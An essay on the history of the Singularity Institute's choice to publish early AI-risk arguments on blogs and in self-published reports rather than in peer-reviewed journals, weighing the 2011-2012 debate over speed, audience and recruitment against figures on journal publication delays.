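# The Case for Bypassing Academic Peer Review in Early AI Risk Research

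## What the Singularity Institute published, and what peer review does

The Singularity Institute was an American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to speed up the development of artificial intelligence. Its purpose later became building Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for humans. Older texts call the institute SIAI, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. For more than a decade, the institute and the writers around it argued that advanced AI could endanger humanity, mostly on mailing lists, on blogs and in self-published reports. Little of this work went through peer review, in which independent specialists assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. Some of those involved later argued that this was the better way to work. Others, including friends of the institute, thought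 it left the arguments unchecked and put off people whose help the institute needed.

### The early writers and their forms

Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and held no academic post, wrote most of the early material. The main work, *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), describes how a friendly AI might work. It is a technical report, meaning a paper that an organisation publishes itself without outside referees, and runs to about 280 pages, including a glossary of more than forty pages and a version history. Fairweather recounts in *Robot Ethics* that it built on an earlier institute document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, which described in the abstract how to create a machine with general intelligence. A short companion piece appeared in May 2001 on KurzweilAI.net, a popular futurist website, and brought the institute new attention. Yudkowsky's 2004 report on Coherent Extrapolated Volition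 (CEV), which contains no citations, proposed that an AI should pursue what humans would want if they knew more and thought better.

Much of the discussion took place on the SL4 mailing list, in private email and in conversation. Critics used similar channels. Bill Hibbard posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) on his personal web page, objecting that the institute had ignored the role politics must play in making AI safe.

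Yudkowsky began blogging in 2006 and wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality, which he finished in 2009. LessWrong, a group blog on rationality where much of the later argument about AI risk appeared, opened that year. The institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. About 600 people attended the second one, according to *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher in this circle, did publish regularly in journals, and he put free copies on his own website.

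The institute's own people published little peer-reviewed work. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *Three new papers on AI risk*, counted five peer-reviewed publications for the years 2000 to 2011. Three were chapters by Yudkowsky in edited books, one on the organisation of general intelligence and two in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. The other two were papers at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, one by Yudkowsky and one by Daniel Dewey, a research associate. None of the five appeared in a journal. Muehlhauser was by then the institute's executive director, so he had every reason to make the count as high as he honestly could.

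### How peer review works

An author submits a manuscript to a journal's editor, who rejects some submissions immediately and sends the rest to referees. The referees, usually two or three unpaid specialists, write reports advising the editor to accept the paper, ask for changes or reject it. Unless the editor rejects the paper at this stage, the author normally revises it and responds to the referees' points before the editor decides again. In single-blind review, the referees know who the author is but the author doesn't know who they are; in double-blind review, neither side knows. Conferences use a shorter version of this process with a fixed deadline. Editors of collected volumes often invite authors first and review their chapters afterwards, so the term "peer reviewed" covers some procedures that are much stricter than others.

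Peer review has four functions, which the people who argued about bypassing it did not always distinguish. The first is filtering. Academics have far more to read than they have time for, and many of them skip work that no referee has passed. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, Muehlhauser (2011) gave the example of Gert-Jan Lokhorst, whom he thought very able and who was interested in the same questions. Lokhorst might never have heard of Yudkowsky, or might have heard of him but not risked his time on work that had not been through a journal.

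Referees also improve papers. One commenter on Muehlhauser (2011), *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, said that a pretty good paper comes back with a detailed list of criticisms and is usually really good by the time it is printed. The same commenter described certification, which differs from filtering because it helps readers decide how far to believe a paper, not whether to read it. Someone who knows the precise topic can judge a paper unaided, but a reader from a nearby field cannot easily tell whether the author has misdescribed a rival theory or picked the earlier literature selectively. Acceptance by a journal is some evidence that specialists looked for such faults.

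The last function is to keep a citable record. A journal fixes one version of a text and promises to preserve it, whereas an author can rewrite a web page overnight. Citation indexes then list the journal version, so later authors can find and dispute it.

These functions can be performed separately, as commenters under Muehlhauser's April post noticed when they argued about Grigori Perelman. In 2002 and 2003, Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem in mathematics, on a preprint server. (A preprint is a paper made public before or without peer review.) He never sent the proof to a journal himself, but specialists checked it anyway. Formal certification took longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, whose rules required a published solution that had stood unchallenged for some years, did not offer him its prize until 2010.

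Perelman's example gives only limited support for bypassing peer review, because he already had a reputation and mathematicians could check his argument line by line. The Singularity Institute's arguments were mostly philosophical, and Muehlhauser estimated that in 2004 only about two dozen works existed on how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves ethically. A field that small had few people qualified to referee a paper, and few who might check one without being asked.

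The institute's own forms of publication did some of what peer review does. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with endorsements from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology writer K. Eric Drexler. These serve as a kind of certification, though an author chooses his endorsers but not his referees. The version history supplies some of the record. On LessWrong, votes and comments filtered posts and sometimes improved them, which was a form of post-publication review.

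### The argument of 2011 and 2012

The debate over journals developed in little more than a year. In March 2011 Muehlhauser urged the Singularity Institute to start publishing in them. He had recently left a job in IT to write about Friendly AI and had never published in a journal himself. He pointed out that the institute was ten years old and, unlike almost any other research institute of that age, had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals. He thought donors would value such papers, and that publishing them would make the institute look less like a cult and reduce the time its staff spent answering elementary questions. He also expected that writing in the language of the existing literature would attract able researchers to the problem.

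Muehlhauser later added a fifth reason to his list, that journal papers invite criticism, some of it valid. A commenter had proposed it, adding that criticism ought to be the main purpose of any publication. Muehlhauser's original case thus rested mainly on certification and reach, and testing the institute's claims was an afterthought.

On 10 April he published a much shorter post arguing the other side. He wrote that he had "recently been made aware of some pretty good reasons" for staying out of journals, and gave four of them in a sentence each. When a reader asked for arguments as full as those in the March post, he declined to elaborate. By December Muehlhauser was executive director, and he told readers in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011) that he talked "almost non-stop" inside the institute about the need to publish its research.

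In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted a long critique of the institute on LessWrong. A central complaint was the lack of outside tests of its work. The next month Alyssa Vance, a writer in the LessWrong community, gave eleven reasons why academic papers are a bad forum for discussing Friendly AI. She argued that papers are not how people spread, criticize and build on ideas. She said she was not calling papers worthless, and allowed that prestige and the demands of grant-givers might justify them.

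Muehlhauser replied on 20 June 2012, linking both of his 2011 posts and saying he no longer agreed with either. He readily conceded Vance's main point, since nearly all discussion of Friendly AI already happened on mailing lists, on forums and in person, and nobody was waiting for a paper to advance the theory. The two disagreed more about the purpose of papers than about how Friendly AI research proceeded. Muehlhauser thought papers had other uses, such as catching the interest of busy people who read only refereed work and forcing the institute's writers to be clear and give references. He added that producing original research had not even occurred to him when he listed these uses.

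### Fifteen reasons, or four

Muehlhauser's four reasons of April 2011 and Vance's eleven overlap heavily, and nearly all of them fall under four heads.

| Reason | Muehlhauser, April 2011 | Vance, June 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Journal articles cost much time, money and expertise; it is easier to work with academics who already publish | A lag of months or years |
| Audience | Articles on websites have had more attention and more good effect | Paywalls; very few readers; few people whom a philosophical paper has ever persuaded; prestige only in a narrow circle; the difficulty of getting anyone to read a paper |
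| Recruitment | – | A community from outside academia; ideas from outside academia |
| Distrust of academic incentives | Journals' aversion to novelty, reviewers' bias and other hoops | Selection for conformity; conclusions first, arguments second; strict and badly run refereeing |

Muehlhauser's suggestion about working with established academics concerns labour, but it does not really bypass peer review, because someone else still goes through the refereeing. Vance's complaint about conclusions refers to a LessWrong maxim, the "bottom line" rule, which holds that an argument someone assembles after settling on a conclusion is no evidence for it. She thought papers break the rule because they open with an abstract. Several commenters answered that researchers usually write the abstract last, when the results are in, and they seem plainly right about that.

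The April list does not mention recruitment. Vance's two items on recruitment both argue from the track record that, because the community and its main ideas had grown up outside journals, whatever had worked before would probably work again. She called these arguments heuristic and did not claim they were airtight. Speed, by contrast, comes up even in the March post, where Muehlhauser granted that the institute's researchers worked faster because they did not have to read "hundreds of mostly useless papers" and then write in the style that journals expect.

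### How far the bypass was a policy

Most of the evidence from before April 2011 suggests that the institute had not made a deliberate choice to reject journals, though these lists alone could give that impression. In February of that year, Karnofsky interviewed members of the staff and wrote up the conversation. They told him that Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into any academic venues that might suit them, and that Peter de Blanc, a research fellow, was trying to place work at the 2011 conference. They listed publishing for prestige and "engagement with the broader intellectual community" as one of their main categories of activity. When Karnofsky said that he saw few impressive achievements, they described their "push to get published in traditional academic journals" as one of the challenges they had set themselves. They blamed the thin results so far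 partly on changes of direction, such as a programming language that Yudkowsky had begun and then dropped.

A commenter in the March 2011 thread gave a still plainer explanation: the institute had nobody who could write such papers except Shulman and the commenter, who was busy with a book. The commenter was almost certainly Yudkowsky. He was working on two books, according to the February interview, and Muehlhauser, replying to him elsewhere in the thread, attributed the same point to him. The commenter also suggested that a professor might supervise a postdoctoral researcher in this kind of work, but said that hiring one would not be easy. Muehlhauser noted in March 2011 that the institute seemed to have no one whose main training was in philosophy. Vance wrote a year later that Salamon, who had left a doctoral programme, was the only one of its directors and staff with an academic background.

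Lack of staff is a real explanation, but the institute also had a choice. It was spending around $500,000 a year in early 2011, according to the interview. More than a third of that, about $15,000 a month, went on a programme that brought promising people to stay and work with the institute for a few months. The institute went ten years without hiring for this skill, which means it gave the skill a low priority, at least implicitly. Yudkowsky's other comments in the March thread show this fairly openly. He wrote that the audience was the general public and competent researchers in general AI, and that philosophers were "not the actual audience". He also doubted that a paper in a philosophy journal would spare anyone from writing a second, readable essay to explain it.

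When Karnofsky asked why the staff had no patents or commercial products to show, they answered that general knowledge about how to build AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands. This further reason for holding work back appears on neither list. It bears on whether to make work public at all, but it gives no reason to prefer a blog to a journal, since anyone can read a blog.

The dates affect how far the lists can be trusted as history. By April 2011 *Creating Friendly AI* was ten years old and the Sequences were complete. The reasons were not wholly new, since someone had already put them to Muehlhauser and one described an existing practice, Shulman's collaboration with established academics. But Vance's points about the community's origins could only have been made afterwards, because they justify working outside academia by its results. The nearest thing to an earlier statement from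 Yudkowsky is a LessWrong reader's recollection of a post in which he said that academia had not rejected his ideas and that he had never done the work of getting its attention. That fits the shortage of people and time better than a considered case against peer review. A reason found afterwards may still be good, but it is weak evidence of why the institute's writers published as they did.

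## Speed: what a journal paper cost in time and labour

Vance and Muehlhauser meant different things when they called journals slow. Vance's list includes the time lag before readers see a paper, whereas Muehlhauser, in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, meant the amount of work the writer has to do. That work includes scholarly reading before writing and the revisions referees ask for afterwards. A writer can start on something else while a journal has the manuscript, but reading and revising use up hours that a small institute could have spent on research. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post questioned this argument, noting that the institute's web articles also took time and money and asking how much more of each it would take to make them fit for a journal.

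### From first discussion to submission

Ideas about Friendly AI usually began in conversation. In June 2012 Muehlhauser described a three-hour discussion he had had the day before with Yudkowsky, Salamon and the computer scientist Paul Christiano. He said they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because they agreed on so much background that nobody had written up. Most of the institute's papers borrowed heavily from mailing lists and LessWrong posts, and he thought that every new area of research starts this way. An experimental psychologist who commented on Vance's post said that academics similarly discuss new work in conference talks and at poster sessions, and read papers to find out what other laboratories are doing. It is a little unfair to compare the speed of a paper with the speed of a conversation, since academics have conversations too.

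In March 2011 Muehlhauser had set out six steps for turning such material into a journal article. He wrote them for philosophy journals, then added a note saying he really meant cognitive science.

The first step is to write in the accepted style, which Muehlhauser thought an author could learn only by reading hundreds of articles. This takes a lot of work, but each author has to do it only once. The second is to use the field's vocabulary and categories, which the 2004 report on CEV had not done, and to argue for a new term before relying on it. The third is to place the paper among earlier work, explaining how other people have answered the question and why this answer is better, with citations throughout. An author must repeat the second and third steps for every new topic. For his paper on Friendly AI, Muehlhauser downloaded everything he could find under about ten keywords, skimmed it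 all, listed the papers that mattered and read those. He was spending eight hours a day on that paper and a book, and said he could not afford to do so for long.

Muehlhauser's fourth step was to send a good third draft to the philosophers whose work it discussed. He expected comments within a month or two, after which the author would revise the paper again and pick a journal. He advised newcomers to start with established but less prestigious journals. Once they had a longer record, they could try the major journals in their field, such as *Minds and Machines* for a paper like CEV. After a couple of successes there, they might try a general philosophy journal such as the *Journal of Philosophy* or *Noûs*. Finally, he advised authors to know their strengths and weaknesses. He called much of the process "a godawful slog" and suggested that people with important ideas but no patience for it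 find a co-author who enjoys research.

The list ends at submission and has no step for answering referees, an understandable gap in advice from someone who had not yet been through the process. It does describe the work of scholarship in detail, and Muehlhauser had some ideas for sharing that work. He thought volunteers with university access could collect the papers, and that Yudkowsky probably should not do the reading himself. He was sceptical about dividing up the writing, because very few people had the training to plan and write a paper in the mainstream style. By 2012 he had research assistants working remotely on the literature. The institute could hire people to do some of the work, but it still needed at least one person who knew how to use the results.

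### Waiting for a decision and for print

Another commenter in the April 2011 thread cited figures for several journals and put the average time to publication at well over a year, approaching two. Björk and Solomon (2013) measured the delay much more broadly in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*. They randomly sampled 135 journals, fifteen from each of nine groups of disciplines, and took twenty articles from each journal, working backwards from the end of 2012. They recorded when the journals received, accepted and published each of the 2,700 articles. The table gives their averages, in rounded months, for seven of the nine groups and for the whole sample.

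| Discipline | Submission to acceptance | Acceptance to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Engineering | 5.0 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Physics | 5.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Social science | 6.2 | 7.9 | 14.1 |
| Arts and letters | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |
| All journals | 6.4 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

Neither philosophy nor computer science has its own group, but arts and letters is probably the closest match for most of what the Singularity Institute wrote. Fourteen months is a long time, but well short of the commenter's two years. That figure fits economics and statistics better, where earlier studies collected by Björk and Solomon found averages of roughly 19 to 24 months.

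About half of the delay in the humanities comes after the referees have finished. Accepted papers wait for copy-editing, typesetting and a place in an issue, which can take a year at a journal with a backlog. Seven journals in the sample had been free to read online since they were founded, and they published accepted papers in 1.8 months on average. The group is small, but it suggests that much of the wait after acceptance came from printing and had little to do with peer review. Many print journals also put accepted papers online before the issue appeared, so the figures for this wait overstate how long readers waited for the text.

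An author could not have predicted much from these averages. Discipline accounted for only 12 per cent of the variation in the time from submission to acceptance, while 56 per cent was between articles in the same journal. Björk and Solomon say this is partly because authors differ greatly in how fast they revise, so the seven months in the humanities include time they spent on revisions. The sample is also biased, because it includes only journals that print the dates of submission and acceptance, and more than half of it came from two large publishers, Elsevier and Springer.

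Published figures from philosophy journals mostly cover the time to a first verdict. The *Journal Survey* best matches the years of the debate. The British Philosophical Association and its American counterpart carried it out at the end of 2014, asking 43 journals about 2011 to 2013. The 38 that answered on this point kept a manuscript in review for 2.7 months on average. Authors who reported to the American Philosophical Association (2024) on verdicts between 2019 and 2023 had waited a similar time, 3.2 months on average, though 15 per cent of them had waited more than six. Nobody can check these reports, and the association's analyst trusted them only for comparing one journal with another.

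The journals that Muehlhauser hoped to reach later were slower. In the same five years, authors waited an average of 5.6 months to hear from the *Journal of Philosophy*. The average on the journal's APA Journal Surveys page, which goes back further, is 7.7 months. The surveys' page for *Mind and Language*, a journal closer to cognitive science, lists 5.1 months to a response and an average publication time of 12.7 months.

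Björk and Solomon's figures all leave out the time a paper loses at journals that reject it. Nearly every journal forbids authors to submit the same manuscript elsewhere at the same time, so a rejected author has to start again at another journal. The Philosophy Journal Insight Project (PJIP 2024) found that philosophy journals accepted 21.1 per cent of submissions on average in 2023. If every submission had that chance independently of the others, a paper would be rejected 3.7 times on average before it was accepted. Editors who rejected a paper without sending it out took 14 days, and external review took 95. The rejections would therefore add a little under two months if they all came straight from editors, and nearly twelve if referees read the paper every time. Real chances are not independent, since good papers are accepted sooner and bad ones may never be. Submitting to prestigious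 journals also takes longer. *Ethics*, for example, accepted only 1.5 per cent of submissions.

### Revising for referees

Journals accept few papers without revision. Of the 69 first verdicts that authors reported for *Mind and Language*, two were outright acceptances and fifteen were requests to revise and resubmit. The journal accepted nine of the twelve revised papers whose outcome authors reported. Björk and Solomon cite a study of five leading economics journals in which the time to acceptance rose from 8.7 months in 1970 to 20.7 months in 1999, mainly because papers went through more rounds of revision.

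None of this shows how many hours an author works, and the only evidence on that is anecdotal. In her exchange with Muehlhauser, Vance said a graduate student had told her of a paper that took hundreds of hours over a full year to get published. Three hundred hours would be seven or eight weeks of full-time work. In a later online discussion of Vance's list, a writer without a doctorate described a 2012 paper written with a co-author who had one. They had presented it at a prestigious conference, but five journals rejected it before a sixth accepted it. At least two years after they wrote it, the paper was still a couple of months from print.

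Muehlhauser's experience was milder. He said that when he wrote two chapters for an edited volume, he used the helpful comments, ignored the rest and ended up with much better papers. Others had told him they received a similar mix of comments.

These cases show what can happen, but not how often it does. Vance's is second-hand, and people are more likely to talk about a journal that treated them badly than one that accepted a paper after small changes. Muehlhauser's chapters went to a book, where an author may be freer to ignore a referee than at a selective journal. The second story is at least consistent with the survey figures, since five rejections are not many more than the average of 3.7 from the simple calculation.

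### One idea by three routes

Suppose a writer at the institute settled on an idea on 1 March 2011. A blog post takes two weeks to write. A scholarly paper takes four months of reading and drafting, six weeks of waiting for comments from philosophers, and two weeks of revision, so it is ready on 1 September. These times are assumptions, except for the six weeks, which is based on Muehlhauser's figure of a month or two. The paper then moves at Björk and Solomon's average pace for arts and letters, and the first journal to receive it accepts it.

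| Route | Readers first see the text | Journal version in print | Writer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 15 March 2011 | Never | Two weeks |
| Preprint, then journal | 1 September 2011 | Early November 2012 | Four and a half months, plus revisions for referees |
| Journal alone | Early November 2012 | Early November 2012 | Four and a half months, plus revisions for referees |

The journal accepts the paper in early April 2012, and if it posts accepted papers online, readers could see the paper soon afterwards. If another journal had rejected it first, after the 2.7 months that philosophy editors reported, the paper would not appear in print until late January 2013.

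Nearly twenty months separate the blog post from the printed article. A preprint cuts fourteen months from that delay but saves the writer no work. The five and a half months between the blog post and the preprint go almost entirely on scholarship, and the writer can save them only by writing something less scholarly.

### What a preprint saves

Muehlhauser himself made the preprint reply to Vance. He said the institute posted most of its peer-reviewed publications on its own website when they were written, instead of waiting months for the publisher. Other fields had long done the same. Björk and Solomon mention that physicists circulate preprints and economists circulate working papers to get around the delay. I think this mostly answers the complaint about waiting.

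Posting a preprint early works less well for the busy people whom Muehlhauser hoped to reach through journals. Anyone who reads only refereed work ignores a preprint until a journal has accepted it, so early posting doesn't reach them any sooner. In the April thread, a commenter from mathematics reported a weaker version of this habit, saying that colleagues were somewhat more likely to look at a preprint if a major journal had already accepted it.

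Vance also asked why the institute should bother with a journal paper if most people read it on the website anyway. She suggested that a well-organised blog post with citations would take fairly little effort. Muehlhauser answered that it might take much more than she thought, and that Yudkowsky in particular found such work very difficult. Once that work was done, a few more changes could turn the text into a paper. This largely answers the commenter who had asked about the extra time and labour a journal requires. Most of the labour goes into scholarship, which a careful web article also needs, and the journal adds formatting, submission and revision.

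Another participant in the 2012 thread thought the literature search worth the effort because, however clever Yudkowsky was, someone else might have had the same idea first and worked it out in detail. A writer who skips the search saves months on one paper but may lose them solving a problem that philosophers have already solved. It is hard to say how often this happened at the institute, but Muehlhauser himself said that the CEV report covered topics philosophers had discussed for centuries.

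Muehlhauser said that if a journal wanted thirty hours of revisions that the institute thought did not improve the paper, the institute would submit it elsewhere. Most academics put up with such demands because their careers depend on publishing in particular journals or satisfying an adviser, but his staff had no such careers to protect. The policy does limit the hours spent on revision. It also has a drawback he did not mention, which is that a new journal means a new wait, and it leaves the authors to judge which criticisms are useless. However useful referees' comments are in general, refereeing is less of a check on authors who can always take the paper to another journal.

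In the ten years after *Creating Friendly AI*, an average humanities paper could have gone from submission to print eight times in a row, so waiting cannot explain the institute's lack of journal articles. Its history suggests that the labour of scholarship, which has little to do with how slow journals are, is a much better explanation.

### arXiv's change of practice in 2025

The preprint reply depends on writers being able to post a paper before review. arXiv, the large preprint server that Perelman used for his proof, no longer allows this for every kind of paper. In autumn 2025 it changed its moderation practice for computer science, so review articles, which survey earlier work, and position papers, which argue for a view, must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before moderators will consider them.

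Much of the institute's early writing would probably have fallen under this rule. The CEV report proposes a goal for AI and argues for it without an experiment or proof, so it looks very like a position paper. Under the present practice, the paper in the example above could not have appeared in arXiv's computer science section in September 2011. It would have had to wait until it was accepted in April 2012, losing half of the fourteen months that a preprint saves.

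The rule does not affect Muehlhauser's reply, however, because he was talking about the institute's own website, where it could post whatever it liked. Papers that report new technical results can still go on arXiv before review. Writers of conceptual arguments have lost early access to a server where computer scientists already look for papers and which keeps dated, citable versions.

arXiv has tightened its rules again since then, because AI tools have made papers much quicker to write. As ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet, reported in May, authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it, for example with invented references, face a one-year ban. After that they may post only papers that a peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a limit on submissions by every author from 1 October and called it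 a stopgap. arXiv had received 40,363 papers in September, against 20,569 in the same month two years earlier, and its moderators are volunteers. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, gives the limit as two submissions a month and three under consideration at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total. She objects that the time of volunteer moderators now determines how much science enters the record.

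A limit of two papers a month would have made no difference to the Singularity Institute, which wrote far fewer. arXiv's requirement that an established researcher endorse first-time contributors might have been more of a nuisance, although the institute knew academics who could have done so.

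## Finding readers and recruits through a blog

Much of Vance's case against papers was that few people would read them. She pointed out that readers outside universities commonly had to pay $30 or more per article, and that serious research involves dozens or even hundreds of articles. She thought that even people inside universities rarely read papers outside their own specialism. She had studied mathematics as an undergraduate but could not understand the titles of most new mathematics papers. Academic books usually had a print run of a few hundred copies, and by her account the average LessWrong post got more views than that.

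Recruitment was a second reason for writing on a blog. Yudkowsky hoped that essays on how to reason well would produce readers who could follow the argument about AI, and that some of them would then join the institute or fund its work.

### Paywalls and readership

Print runs understate how many people read academic books, because a few hundred library copies can reach far more than a few hundred readers. One commenter on Vance's post knew nobody who owned any academic books, but said the local university library was full of them.

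Muehlhauser had a better answer to the paywall complaint. He agreed that virtually nobody read the institute's papers in journals and books, but said that the free copies on its website, like those of Bostrom's group at Oxford, had far more readers. The institute needed the publishers' permission to post them. A commenter had warned in 2011 that authors might have to pay for open access or keep the article off the web, but by 2012 the institute had all its publications online.

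One reader complained that the papers came only as PDF files, which they found nearly as off-putting as a paywall. Muehlhauser had looked into the cost of making web versions and decided they were not yet worth the money. Several others in the thread preferred PDFs.

Vance also argued that papers bring no fame outside a small part of society. Her example was John Ioannidis, a medical researcher well known for *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Few people outside his field had heard of his earlier paper on genetic association studies, although she said it had more citations. The example shows that citations don't guarantee public attention, but it does little to support her case against papers, because the famous work was also a journal paper. It appeared in an open-access journal, and readers could understand its title without specialist knowledge.

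Neither Vance nor Muehlhauser gave visitor figures for LessWrong, but the site's reader surveys offer a rough substitute. *2023 survey results* (2024), a post by that survey's organiser, lists the number of responses to each earlier survey, including 166 in 2009, 1,090 in 2011, 1,195 in 2012, a peak of 3,083 in 2016 and 61 in 2020. These are minimum figures for readership, since most visitors never fill in a questionnaire. They are poor for comparing years, because the response depends on where the organiser advertises. More than a thousand people answered in the year Muehlhauser wrote his two posts, which exceeds Vance's figure of a few hundred copies for an academic book. The counts do not show how many of those people had read anything about AI.

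### The public and the AI researchers

Yudkowsky had said his intended readers were the general public and AI researchers. He added, of any philosopher with something to contribute, "let them rewrite it in English". A blog suits the public, but less clearly suits people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Muehlhauser replied that AGI researchers read journals such as *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*, so in his view Yudkowsky's choice of audience was a reason to publish there.

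Muehlhauser had some evidence that the institute's ideas were not reaching specialists. He had read about 80 per cent of the literature on machine ethics, the academic study of how to make machines behave ethically, and thought it had not caught up with where Yudkowsky had been in about 2001. His admiration for Yudkowsky may have influenced that judgement. Still, *Creating Friendly AI* had been free online for ten years, so the gap he noticed suggests that making a text freely available does not ensure that specialists will read it.

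Another commenter doubted that a lack of journal articles explained specialists' silence about the institute's work. *Time* magazine had mentioned the institute's plan to build Friendly AI, so any curious specialist could have looked it up. If specialists had heard of the idea and not followed it up, lack of interest would explain their silence just as well as lack of access would. Muehlhauser thought some might have started reading the CEV report and stopped when they met its unfamiliar terms.

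Karnofsky, an outsider, raised the same problem in his February 2011 interview with the staff, telling them that the people best placed to judge their arguments seemed mostly to ignore them. The staff replied that a friend of the community had joined Google's AGI team and that another might follow. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky still wrote that the staff's blog posts, rationality training and popular books did not seem to be engaging the people most likely to matter in building AGI. A LessWrong reader reposted that passage for discussion as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. One or two hires at Google are weak evidence against him. The blog had clearly found readers, but by 2012 the institute could show little evidence that it had reached the researchers.

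### Yudkowsky's reasons for writing the Sequences

Yudkowsky gave his own account in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, a 2009 essay reprinted on the website Read the Sequences. He argued that many causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, gain when people reason better, because it takes a little more rationality than usual to see the case for them. He considered his own institute an extreme case. After "years of bogging down", he wrote, he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". "Recursed" is a programming term, which here means that he set his main task aside to finish another that it depended on.

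He expected many of the people he trained to leave for other causes, and he thought that was fine, since his cause would gain some of the people others had trained. For this exchange to work, each writer had to be able to stop talking about their own cause for a while, even if they thought it the best in the world. Arguments over which cause deserved the most support belonged in specialised venues.

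He also had a psychological reason for holding back. Someone had pointed out to him that telling donors "this is the best thing you can do" had not worked well for one organisation, while the X-Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for feats of technology, had done very well by telling rich people about a cool thing they could do. Claiming to be the best cause sets a higher burden of proof and invites comparison with every other good cause, without adding much motivation. Supporters of unusual projects were also few and scattered. If they all thought of themselves as rationalists too, finding ten of them in any given city would be more likely.

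This essay is better evidence of motive than the lists of 2011 and 2012 because Yudkowsky wrote it while he was finishing the Sequences, before anyone had pressed the institute about journals. It explains why he wrote about reasoning for general readers, but it doesn't mention journals or give any reason the institute couldn't also have sent its argument about AI to one. A more mundane factor may have been his writing speed, since he notes on his personal website that, for some reason, he writes "extremely slowly in formal mode".

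The argument about AI also needed a lot of preparation. Vance described the Sequences as having large "inferential distances", meaning that a reader has to take in many earlier steps before the later ones make sense. For example, Muehlhauser said in 2011 that people often asked why programmers could not simply tell an AI to maximise human happiness, and that the institute answered by sending them to dozens of posts and articles that depended on one another. A blogger can explain such steps one at a time and see from the comments where readers get lost, while a 20-page paper has to assume most of them or cite earlier explanations.

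The drawback of this method was length. When Vance said that it was hard to get people to read papers, Muehlhauser answered that it was harder to get them to read the Sequences. She called the comparison unfair, since it is harder to get people to read anything long, and asked him to compare a paper with a single post of the same length. He replied that a paper had sometimes summarized what took Yudkowsky thirty posts, but he dropped the point because a summary can be written without a journal.

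Yudkowsky's series spread beyond his own cause, as he had hoped. The introduction to *Rationality: A-Z*, an edited collection of the posts, describes them as a guide to formative ideas behind LessWrong, the institute, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and substantial parts of the effective altruism movement. CFAR is a training organisation that the institute spun off in 2012. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

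### How staff and donors arrived

Recruitment was an official activity by early 2011. The staff Karnofsky interviewed listed "evangelism" among their main kinds of work, which they described as interesting more people and preparing for a team that would one day build a Friendly AI. They said their programme for visiting fellows had almost paid for itself in donations. A "Rationality Bootcamp" would replace it that June. Karnofsky's notes do not cover how the fellows first heard of the institute or what share of them came through the blog.

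Vance's argument from the community's track record was also weak, and she acknowledged that she had not analysed in depth what had brought people in. Someone without an academic career could still have been persuaded by a paper, especially one that is free online.

Academic publications helped persuade Muehlhauser himself. He had been writing about the philosophy of religion and thought talk of a coming "singularity" rather silly, having read only bits of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Then he came across the arguments of I. J. Good, Yudkowsky and David Chalmers, which changed his mind. Good, a statistician, had published his argument in an academic volume in 1965, and Chalmers, a philosopher, had published his in a journal in 2010. Muehlhauser quit his job because the institute had accepted him as a visiting fellow.

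LessWrong helped to attract an experimental psychologist at a university, who commented on Vance's post. The psychologist was new to the site and had an entirely academic background, but was impressed by it and was about to fly to San Francisco to discuss joining CFAR. The psychologist disputed Vance's claim that the community's ideas had come from outside academia, since academics had long studied cognitive biases and Bayesian decision theory. The psychologist also thought that the more research the two organisations published, the more academics would see them as a viable place to work.

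The staff told Karnofsky that they had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Of this, $250,000, or between a third and a half, came from the investor Peter Thiel. They also said that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal to their ideas, and had found none and become a donor.

Tallinn's story fits the hope that people who examined the argument would support it, although it doesn't show whether the Sequences had prepared him. Thiel's fits less well. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that he had found no public statement in which Thiel endorsed the institute's specific views, and that Thiel's talks at the Singularity Summit suggested he disagreed with them. He thought Thiel might be giving because of the Summit, or out of a general interest in ambitious technology. A commenter with some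 experience of Wikimedia, the charity behind Wikipedia, said that many small gifts from readers make a charity less dependent on large donors and make the readers feel part of the team, but thought the institute lacked a wide enough readership to raise money that way.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

The most detailed evidence on how people entered the field comes from some years later. Between September and November 2020, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were doing or considering longtermist work, which aims mainly to improve the far future. Reducing the risks of advanced AI is a large part of that work. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy invited people whose careers its staff and advisers expected to do unusual amounts of good, and 217 of them answered.

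The respondents first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated how much each item on a list of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy explains that an influence scored ten points if it had "helped a lot", three if it had helped and one if it had slightly helped, with matching deductions for hindrance. Rose compared four measures of influence, two from the open questions and two from the list, and recommended giving them about equal weight.

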